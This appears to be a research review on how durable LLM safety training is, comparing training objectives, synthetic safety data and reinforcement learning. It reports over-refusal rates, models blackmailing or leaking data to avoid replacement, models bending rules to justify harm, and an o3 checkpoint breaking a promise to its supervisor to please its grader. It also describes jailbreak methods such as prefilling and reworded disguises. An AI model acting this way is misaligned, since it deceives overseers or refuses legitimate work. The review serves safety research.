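Protecting the first tokens also helps during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, making it strong for the first five tokens and weak afterward. Training on 100 harmful examples then raised the unsafe rate only to 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the penalty was weak at every position. Like the other precautions for fine-tuning services, this one can't protect an open-weight model.

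### Three objectives compared inside the network

Different objectives might also leave refusal in different parts of a network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained each model in three ways:

- Plain SFT on example answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the example answers begin with reasoning about whether the request is harmful.
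- ORPO, a preference method that raises the odds of a good answer relative to a bad one.

The table shows unsafe rates on two sets of adversarial prompts, and how often the models refused harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
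| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The safety comparison between ORPO and the two SFT methods isn't equal, because they were trained on different data. The SFT methods used 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000 safety examples. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it a different set of 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. If all of them concern safety, ORPO had nearly three times as much safety data, which could partly explain its apparent clear lead on safety.

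Comparing the two SFT methods is fairer, although the reasoning adds tokens to each example. Reasoning helped Llama a lot on StrongREJECT, which combines direct requests with six standard disguises. It made almost no difference to either model on WildJailbreak, whose prompts are more varied.

To locate refusal, Nguyen and colleagues ran pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and measured the effect on refusal. They looked at attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's representation separately. The late layers had the largest effect on refusal in every model.

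The location of refusal depends on both the model and the training objective. In Llama, the most influential component after plain SFT was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented SFT, it was the MLP block in layer 31, which strongly promoted refusal (+0.90). ORPO spread the effect across several MLP blocks. Qwen relied mainly on MLP blocks under every objective. Those near the top promoted refusal after plain SFT and ORPO, but the block in layer 31 suppressed it after reasoning-augmented SFT (−0.36).

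Nguyen and colleagues want refusal to be spread over many components, to be separable from general ability, and to be correctable with small, local edits. None of the objectives achieved all of this:

- Plain SFT concentrated refusal in a few attention heads in Llama, and that model was especially vulnerable to role-play and similar disguises.
- ORPO distributed refusal more widely, but the models turned down about a third of the harmless prompts.
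- Reasoning-augmented SFT allowed partial correction, but the model has to write its reasoning first, which makes every answer more expensive.

Separability was also poor in Llama. Nguyen and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal activity to make refusal more likely. At the higher strength they tested, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from about 30% to between 0% and 4% for all three objectives. Editing a single attention head made Llama repeat itself, and did little to reduce unsafe answers in Gemma after plain SFT. The criteria have no numerical thresholds, so the verdict is partly a matter of judgment. The study also didn't test durability under fine-tuning.

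### Other comparisons with similar amounts of data

OpenAI's safe-completion experiment changed the kind of safety training but not the amount, and it is the best-controlled comparison on a model close to commercial scale. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training helped only with requests that had both legitimate and harmful uses, a known weakness of refusal training, and made little difference for openly malicious ones. Because the prompts came from ordinary users and were not deliberate attacks, the result is weaker evidence about how shallow safety training is.

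Two methods for training reasoning models also gave very different results with the same prompts. SafePath teaches a model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first." *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead trains a model on complete refusals that it wrote itself, including the reasoning. The average unsafe rate was 11.5% for SafePath and 4.5% for ThinkSafe. Both methods used the same number of prompts, but ThinkSafe's examples probably contain many more safety tokens.

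More training on the same objective doesn't always help. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), more compute for SFT didn't improve the balance between unsafe answers and wrongful refusals, and the learning rate mattered more. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a model could fit its refusal data almost perfectly and still be easy to attack. Its method disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. A small but varied set of disturbances gave most of the benefit of the full set, so variety mattered more than number. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to adopt a safe role, and on most base models, prefilling weakened safety less after this training than after standard SFT.

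### How far training moves a model

A long training run can change a model only slightly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning on the same prompts. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained by SFT.

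The KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from answers the model already produces. Suppose that, when asked for something harmful, a model gives refusal A 6% of the time, refusal B 4% of the time and a harmful answer otherwise. Rewarding any refusal keeps the ratio between A and B, so a fully trained model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its KL divergence from the old model is $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, which is the smallest possible for a model that always refuses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples that all use refusal B would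 produce B every time, and the divergence would be $\log_2 25$, about 4.6 bits.

Shenfeld and colleagues checked this explanation with four training methods. The two that learned from the model's own current answers kept it close to the original model, and the two that used fixed answers moved it further, whether or not they also trained on bad answers. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned, not on the algorithm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) adds a reason for forgetting, based on a simplified mathematical model. Even when every example answer is correct, SFT also teaches the examples' style, which can disturb what the model learned before.

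None of Shenfeld and colleagues' tasks concerned safety, but *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found a similar relationship for safety. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, models lost more of their safety reward the more their outputs had changed, and larger models lost less.

Distance isn't a complete explanation, however. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model's outputs almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092 on one measure), yet one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason for caution about long answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, its argument implies:

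$$\text{loss of reward on the old task} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}H\bar{D}}$$

$H$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average divergence per token. With an average divergence of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.22 for a 100-token answer. For a 10,000-token answer, the limit is above 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. A tiny change at each token could still matter over a long agent task.

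Reinforcement learning also seemed to leave most of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference training changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. After more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights in DeepSeek's R1-Zero were unchanged. The DPO stage of the smaller Tülu 3 model, which included safety prompts, left 81% unchanged. Training only the weights that had changed produced nearly the same model.

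Later work largely attributes this to rounding. Most training uses a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same. For example, a weight of 0.02 needs a change of roughly 0.00008 to register, and a typical step in their experiments changes it by about 0.000003. Training keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up, so more of the rounded weights change over a full run. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same rounding effect in a model with 30 billion weights.

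When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers, performance was identical and there were no longer any unchanged weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that the pattern is a surface effect, but think rounding is only part of the cause. With a more careful test, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. Separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions, which suggests that the pretrained network influences where updates occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that different runs don't share their main directions of change. Both findings could be true if runs change the same regions in different ways.

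GPU-hours are a poor guide to how much a training stage changes a model, so a small share of GPU-hours is weak evidence for the "too little training" explanation. A short stage of safety SFT could change a model more than much longer reinforcement learning. But as the prefilling results show, a larger change doesn't necessarily make safety deeper, because it can be confined to the first few tokens of a response.

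### The case for volume

The evidence that the kind of training matters more than the amount comes mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion weights and at most tens of thousands of examples. A better objective may also need a lot of training before it generalizes. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the amount also matters, even with the right kind of example. When they raised the share of sampled training examples that began with a harmful opening from 25% to 100%, the rate of unsafe responses after 160 prefilled tokens fell from 14.8% to 5.2%.

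Rankings of training methods on small models may not hold for larger ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared training methods on grade-school mathematics. In models with 1.5 billion weights, SFT was the best of the methods that use fixed data, and SimPO, a preference method, was the worst. In models with 7 billion, SimPO gained 10 points and SFT gained less than 1.

The amount of data can also change the ranking. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) varied both the method and the number of training problems on a mathematics benchmark:

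| Method | 100 problems | 500 problems | 7,500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| DPO | 67% to 71% | 74% | 78% |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 49% | 70% | 48% |

GRPO beat SFT by 9 points with 500 problems but lost by 24 points with 7,500. According to the paper, attempts increasingly fell on problems the model had already solved, and the unsolved ones almost never produced a success to learn from. Safety training could stall similarly, because a model that refuses every training prompt gets the same reward each time and has nothing left to learn from those prompts.

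### Varying both at once

An experiment with one amount of data can't distinguish a kind of training that starts out better from one that improves faster. Suppose the unsafe rate for training method $m$ follows a power law in the number of safety examples $S$:

$$U_m(S) = A_m S^{-b_m}$$

Suppose method A has an unsafe rate of 20% at 1,000 examples and an exponent of 0.1, while method B has a rate of 30% and an exponent of 0.3. A looks better at 1,000 examples, but at 100,000 its rate has fallen to 12.6% and B's to 7.5%, so a researcher with a small budget would recommend the wrong method.

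A better experiment would extend the durability test proposed earlier, which varies only the amount of safety data, to four kinds of training: ordinary refusals, recovery examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning with a safety reward. Testing each kind at four sizes, from 1,000 to 1 million examples, would give 16 combinations. Each combination would need several runs and a record of the tokens and compute used. The researchers would also measure prompt robustness and reach, and repeat all 16 combinations on a much larger model.

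No published experiment appears to have varied both the amount and the kind of safety training and measured durability. The closest is *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which trained models on bare refusals, on explanations of why a request is a problem, or on both, with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. Models trained on explanations alone wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests at every size, so the kind of training still mattered after an eightfold increase in data. But the experiment measured over-refusal, and it varied the content of the answers, not the training objective. Fu and colleagues' test of self-distillation at several data sizes also varied both factors, but only for two methods and over a tenfold range.

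Cost is probably not the main obstacle for small models. Wang and colleagues needed about 6 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-weight model on 1,000 safety examples. At that rate, running each of the 16 combinations once would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $53,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning and repeated runs would add to this, but the 16 basic runs would take about 2% of the GPU-hours used to train Olmo 3.

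## Synthetic data as a way to enlarge safety training

People can't reasonably write a million safety examples or hundreds of millions of safety tokens, so developers have language models write them. If safety training is shallow because there is too little of it, adding synthetic data should make it deeper. Several groups tried this at scale in 2026 and got very different results, and the amount of data explains little of the difference.

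### How models write safety data

The simplest method is to have a model reword existing harmful requests, for example as role-play, fiction or coded messages, so that the model in training learns to recognize them in disguise. A developer can also collect disguises that have already worked. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, attack a model automatically, turn the successful attacks into training examples, retrain the model and repeat. Across four models, this cut the average success rate of a multi-turn attack not used in the training from 86% to 31%.

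Templates are a second way to multiply requests. A template is a request with blanks in place of the words that make it harmful, and a model fills the blanks in many ways.

A developer can sample several answers from the model it plans to train and keep only those that a judge model approves. It can also have a model improve a draft. Kutasov and colleagues revised drafts in this way to produce conversations about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted a user's request, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of its constitution in view. Models trained on the finished conversations misbehaved in about 1% of agent tests, compared with 19% when the final rewrite was skipped. Skipping the revision of the request made almost no difference.

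A fourth method produces documents rather than conversations. These include invented news articles, research papers and stories about how an AI behaves or should behave. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the facts in Claude's constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

### From 2,500 requests to 1.8 million

The multilingual dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026 shows how templates work. Models with safety training often refuse to translate or paraphrase a harmful request, which makes it hard to use them as generators. A template avoids most of these refusals because the harmful words are missing. The pipeline has seven steps:

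1. Google's Gemma 4, in a version with 31 billion weights, finds the words that make a request harmful and replaces each with a labeled blank, such as "illicit substance".
2. A larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss checks that the template still makes sense.
3. Gemma translates the text around the blanks, and gpt-oss checks the translation. Two paraphrases bring the total to three templates for each request in each language.
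4. Gemma fills each template with up to five sets of harmful terms, giving as many as 15 harmful prompts.
5. Gemma also fills the blanks with harmless terms, so that a model can't learn to refuse on the basis of phrasing alone.
6. For some prompts, Gemma substitutes local groups, events or institutions, using a description of the culture that it wrote earlier.
7. The judge checks the finished prompts. Gemma then writes refusals and helpful answers, which the judge also checks.

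Combining 2,500 requests with 44 languages gave 110,000 pairs, and 109,425 of them produced a valid template. The final 1.8 million prompts include about 207,000 harmless ones and 97,000 with local references. The team kept 500 of the original requests, and everything derived from them, out of the training data.

Training on this material greatly reduced harmful answers, but its two stages had different effects, as the scores between them show.

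| Model | Measure | Original | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Unsafe rate | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Apertus 8B | Harmless prompts refused | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe rate | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmless prompts refused | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe rate | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless prompts refused | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

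SFT produced most of the gain in safety and all of the extra refusals. Preference training on pairs of the model's own answers then mainly reduced those refusals. Safety improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others, so the models learned more than a list of translated requests. However, these results all measure prompt robustness, and the team didn't test whether the gains last after further fine-tuning.

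### Safety Mid-Training

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, moved safety data to an earlier stage of training and tested what happened afterward. They started with 185,000 prompts, of which 77% were harmless tasks such as mathematics and general instructions. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document covering the goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences of answering and the best way to respond, then wrote its reasoning and an answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the results and passed 92% of the reasoning samples but only 61% of the documents on the first attempt, so the base model retried the failures.

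The resulting corpus had about 367,000 records and 200 million tokens. If records about harmful prompts were as long as the others, only about 46 million of those tokens would count as safety training in the narrow sense.

The table shows average unsafe rates for three sizes of Qwen3. The later fine-tuning used 9,000 general examples and no safety prompts.

| Training | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
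|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.4% | 34.1% | 25.4% |
| General fine-tuning only | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Safety midtraining only | 8.4% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Safety midtraining, then general fine-tuning | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

The effect remained almost unchanged in the two larger models and persisted after reinforcement learning on 5,000 general prompts. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of reinforcement learning lowered the 4-billion-weight model's final safety score by 13.2 points without midtraining and by 1.4 points with it.

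This is good evidence of durability, but the later fine-tuning was unusually gentle. Its example answers followed the same pattern of reasoning as the midtraining data, and a system prompt, also used in the tests, told the model to consider the user's intent and the consequences of its response. The model therefore kept practising the reasoning that was supposed to make it safe, even though the general examples contained no safety prompts. A customer's dataset of terse answers would not provide that practice, and Zhao and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning on harmful examples.

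They attribute much of the benefit to the stage at which the model sees the data. The 4-billion-weight model had an unsafe rate of 22.8% when they used the reasoning records for ordinary SFT and 7.5% when they used the same records for midtraining. But the rate was 10.8% after SFT on just 9,000 examples the model had written itself, half of them about safety. Oddly, SFT on twenty times as many reasoning records did much worse, and the advantage of midtraining looks much smaller next to the 10.8% baseline.

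Zhao and colleagues also tried two larger sets of synthetic data from other groups, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion tokens. After general fine-tuning, the 4-billion-weight model had unsafe rates of 14.5% and 17.3% with these sets, compared with 7.6% with the team's own 200 million tokens. Using six to thirteen times as many tokens gave no advantage, though the comparison somewhat favors the team's data because the 1.3-billion-token set, which came from *Alignment Pretraining*, mostly concerns deception and power-seeking by AIs, not harmful requests from users.

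Generating and filtering the data took three to five days on four GPUs for each model size, while midtraining the 4-billion-weight model took nine hours on the same machine. Producing the data therefore took 8 to 13 times as many GPU-hours as training, so a safety share based only on the training run would leave out nearly all of the computing.

### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

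Anthropic's Model Spec Midtraining, from May 2026, uses documents to influence what a model learns from later examples. In the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, one set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another attributed them to a liking for American things. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same cheese examples, which fit either explanation. The documents led the first model to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second to take more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

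Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model managing a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a specification that explains why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and trained two models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification. They then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations, with no agent tasks.

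Combining the documents with fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on answers that included reasoning about the specification, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents alone also lowered the rates far less than the combination did.

With the documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. But the advantage shrank as the number of examples rose toward 80,000. For Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods brought misbehavior close to zero. This somewhat supports the "too little training" explanation, since more of the same fine-tuning solved the problem as far as this test could measure.

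The content of the documents mattered even when their volume didn't change. Some models trained on a specification with five bare rules twisted the rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of about the same length reduced it only to 12%.

Kutasov and colleagues found similar benefits in models closer to Anthropic's products. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, and the team expects a larger set of documents to reduce the rate further.

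### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI got much weaker results in March 2026, using documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. *Alignment Pretraining* had trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training tokens, those models chose the worse of two actions in 9% of test scenarios, down from 45%. Adding the documents only at the very end worked nearly as well. After post-training, the rate was 15.2% with 500 million synthetic tokens at the end and 13.2% with 5.5 billion spread throughout. But the paper's post-training included no reinforcement learning for reasoning.

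OpenAI tested whether the effect would carry over to a larger model with modern post-training. It took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. Each set had about 340 million tokens. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

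On two-choice questions like those the documents were based on, training on the good documents gave the best results and training on the bad ones gave the worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions from a textbook that the documents hadn't drawn on.

The ranking did not hold on tests less closely related to the documents. OpenAI's chat tests covered deception, compliance with its Model Spec and a blackmail scenario, among other things. The models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on all but two of these tests. The model trained on good documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents. All three had similar average scores on agent tasks, which included impossible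 coding problems that test whether a model will cheat.

OpenAI offers several possible explanations. Documents about misbehavior may make the issue more salient, so that a model learns good behavior more efficiently during reinforcement learning, which would explain why the bad documents sometimes helped. Either kind of document might also have made the model better at recognizing tests, which would raise its scores without making it any safer. Demonstrations or explanations of a specification might work better than invented scenarios. Adding the documents earlier in pretraining might make their effect last longer. Finally, 340 million tokens may be too few.

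For a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, the share would be:

$$\frac{340 \times 10^{6}}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.0023\%$$

That is one token in 44,000. *Alignment Pretraining* used a share about 440 times as large, 1% of tokens, when it spread its documents throughout training. To match that, OpenAI would have needed 150 billion tokens, or about 100 million documents of the length it used. OpenAI's test was far too small if the share matters, but if the number of tokens matters, it wasn't much smaller than the 500 million tokens that worked at the end of training in the original study.

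Li and colleagues succeeded with 41 million tokens, which makes a simple shortage of data a less likely explanation. Their documents explained principles that the later fine-tuning demonstrated, whereas nothing in OpenAI's post-training built on the documents.

### Testing larger amounts

In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using up to 1 billion tokens and models of up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter that shares out work fairly or choose the cheapest crews to maximize profit.

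They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%, though the model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation. Across three models, the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

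The documents also only partly taught the models to follow rules that the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of those two clauses in the documents with general descriptions.

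The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a separate model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often cited the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

These results help reconcile Anthropic's findings with OpenAI's. Documents seem to work well when later training demonstrates the same principles, and poorly when it omits or contradicts them. The evidence comes mostly from one artificial task, usually with a single training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. But a developer that relies on documents would need to check its other training data for conflicts, because a few bad examples could outweigh a very large corpus.

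### Repetition, inherited errors and over-refusal

A lack of compute wouldn't stop a developer from generating 150 billion tokens of synthetic data. At two operations per weight per token, a model with 32 billion weights would need about $10^{22}$ operations, or 0.3% of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Rejected drafts and inefficient use of hardware would add computing time, but making the data varied would be harder than finding the compute.

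The 1.8 million multilingual prompts come from 2,500 requests, or about 720 prompts per request. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided the most obvious repetition by filling the harmful blanks with more than 2.8 million distinct terms, though blanks for software vulnerabilities still tended to get famous names such as EternalBlue. They found that adding more paraphrases or terms per template brought diminishing gains. The *Alignment Pretraining* documents are even more concentrated, with about 2,800 examples of good behavior for each of 2,671 scenarios. A developer can keep adding documents to such a corpus without covering any new situations.

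Synthetic data can also inherit the generator's mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues first trained on 10,000 transcripts in which Claude resisted temptations like those in their agent tests. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, while transcripts with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked worse than checking only whether Claude acted correctly, probably because that model was also poor at judging these situations.

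A generator can also describe a problem that isn't in the prompt. In one example document from Zhao and colleagues, the base model describes the question "How do I give someone bruises?" as an attempt to get around a refusal with a fictional pretext, but the question contains no pretext. Training on many such documents could teach a model to suspect manipulation where there is none.

Label errors are harder to notice because every prompt derived from a mislabeled request repeats the error. In the multilingual data, a prompt keeps the harm category of its English original, even if a local name makes it more serious. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. If the reviewers are right, some of the examples meant to prevent over-refusal teach a model to answer requests it should decline.

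Harmless examples are still essential. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts while keeping the total amount of midtraining data fixed. With no harmful prompts, the 4-billion-weight model had an unsafe rate of 47%. With 25%, the unsafe rate was below 9%, and the model refused fewer than 10% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. With only harmful prompts, the unsafe rate fell to zero, but the model refused 88% of those harmless prompts, and its average score on general tasks dropped from over 81% to 45%.

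## Safety after large-scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks has grown a lot since 2024. If safety training is shallow because it is a small share of all training, that growth should have made safety training shallower. But developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward honesty or caution, and if they do, its growth might make safety training less shallow.

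### Unsafe answers at each stage of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released copies of Olmo 3 from every stage of its training, so outsiders can see when its behavior changed. In a November 2026 audit, Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, including five, called RL-Zero, that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They gave each version 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the responses. The table shows the percentage of each version's responses that were judged unsafe.

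| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| RL-Zero, general tasks | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
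| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, following exact instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from SFT. It lowered Think's SORRY-Bench rate by 30 points, and the two later stages together lowered it by only about one more. Instruct was safest right after SFT, partly because it had been trained on Think's safety examples before it was trained on its own.

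Preference training then made both versions less safe, as it had with Tülu 3. Reinforcement learning partly reversed this in Think, but Instruct improved on only one of the two tests. Some of these differences are tiny, such as Instruct's rise on SORRY-Bench from about 13 unsafe answers after SFT to 17 at the end of training. Its rise on AILuminate, from about 58 to about 118, is harder to dismiss.

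The RL-Zero versions had no refusal training to preserve. Training with rewards for general tasks made the model much less safe than the base model, presumably because it got better at answering any request. Training it to follow exact instructions made it safer, although the rewards had nothing to do with safety. A model can also score well on safety without refusing if its answers are vague or useless.

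Latif and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because Think and Instruct also differ in their data and objectives. The same goes for the RL-Zero versions. The base model also received its prompts in a different format from the later versions. The audit does show that reinforcement learning without a safety dataset left most of the refusals from SFT in place, at least for fairly direct requests and a modest amount of training.

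### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Users of Qwen3 can switch its written reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so the two modes can be compared without differences in training data affecting the result. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of the model on the same two sets of requests.

| Model size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Unsafe reasoning, thinking on |
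|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% |

Thinking made the final answers less safe at every model size, though the difference for the largest model could be due to chance. The gap widens to between 5 and 13 points if harmful content in the reasoning also counts. Users of an open-weight model can usually read that reasoning, so they may see harmful content even if the model refuses in its final answer.

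The switch changes only how the model answers, so the comparison can't measure the effect of a training stage. The two larger models also ran with compressed weights. Still, the same safety training gave less protection when the model reasoned first. OpenAI saw the reverse with o1, which resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o after deliberative alignment taught it to reason about a safety policy. Reasoning probably helps safety mainly when training has taught the model to use it for that purpose.

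### Differences between commercial models

The audit also included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were between 3.4% and 5.5%, no better than the 3.0% of the small Olmo 3 Instruct model after SFT. Direct requests are evidently too easy a test to show what the additional training achieved.

Rewording the requests using Latif and colleagues' 20 styles made the differences between the models clearer. The table shows how often each model complied in this test, according to SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is stricter than Claude Haiku.

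| Model | Original requests | Most effective style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 58.6% | 98.0% |

An appeal to logic was the most effective style for both Claude models. GPT-5.5 did best, but about a fifth of its responses to the original requests were empty or blocked by a filter, and the audit counted these as safe. Some of its advantage may therefore come from filtering.

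### Reward-seeking in an o3 training run

We can't tell from a model's unsafe rate why it behaves well. It may have learned to be honest, or to work out what earns reward from its grader, the program or model that scores its output. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and introduces a way to distinguish it from the first.

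Their method changes a model's beliefs about its grader and measures whether its behavior follows. They write thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader rewards one thing while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. One copy of the model trains on these documents, and another copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. For a behavior $f$ that occurs at rate $R$:

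$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader favors } f,\ \text{other opposes } f) - R(\text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{other favors } f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents are necessary because a capable model may suspect a test and change its behavior if it reads about a grader's preference in its prompt.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that taught o3 capabilities, before any safety training. They started with trivial questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend toward the grader was strong on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

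They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

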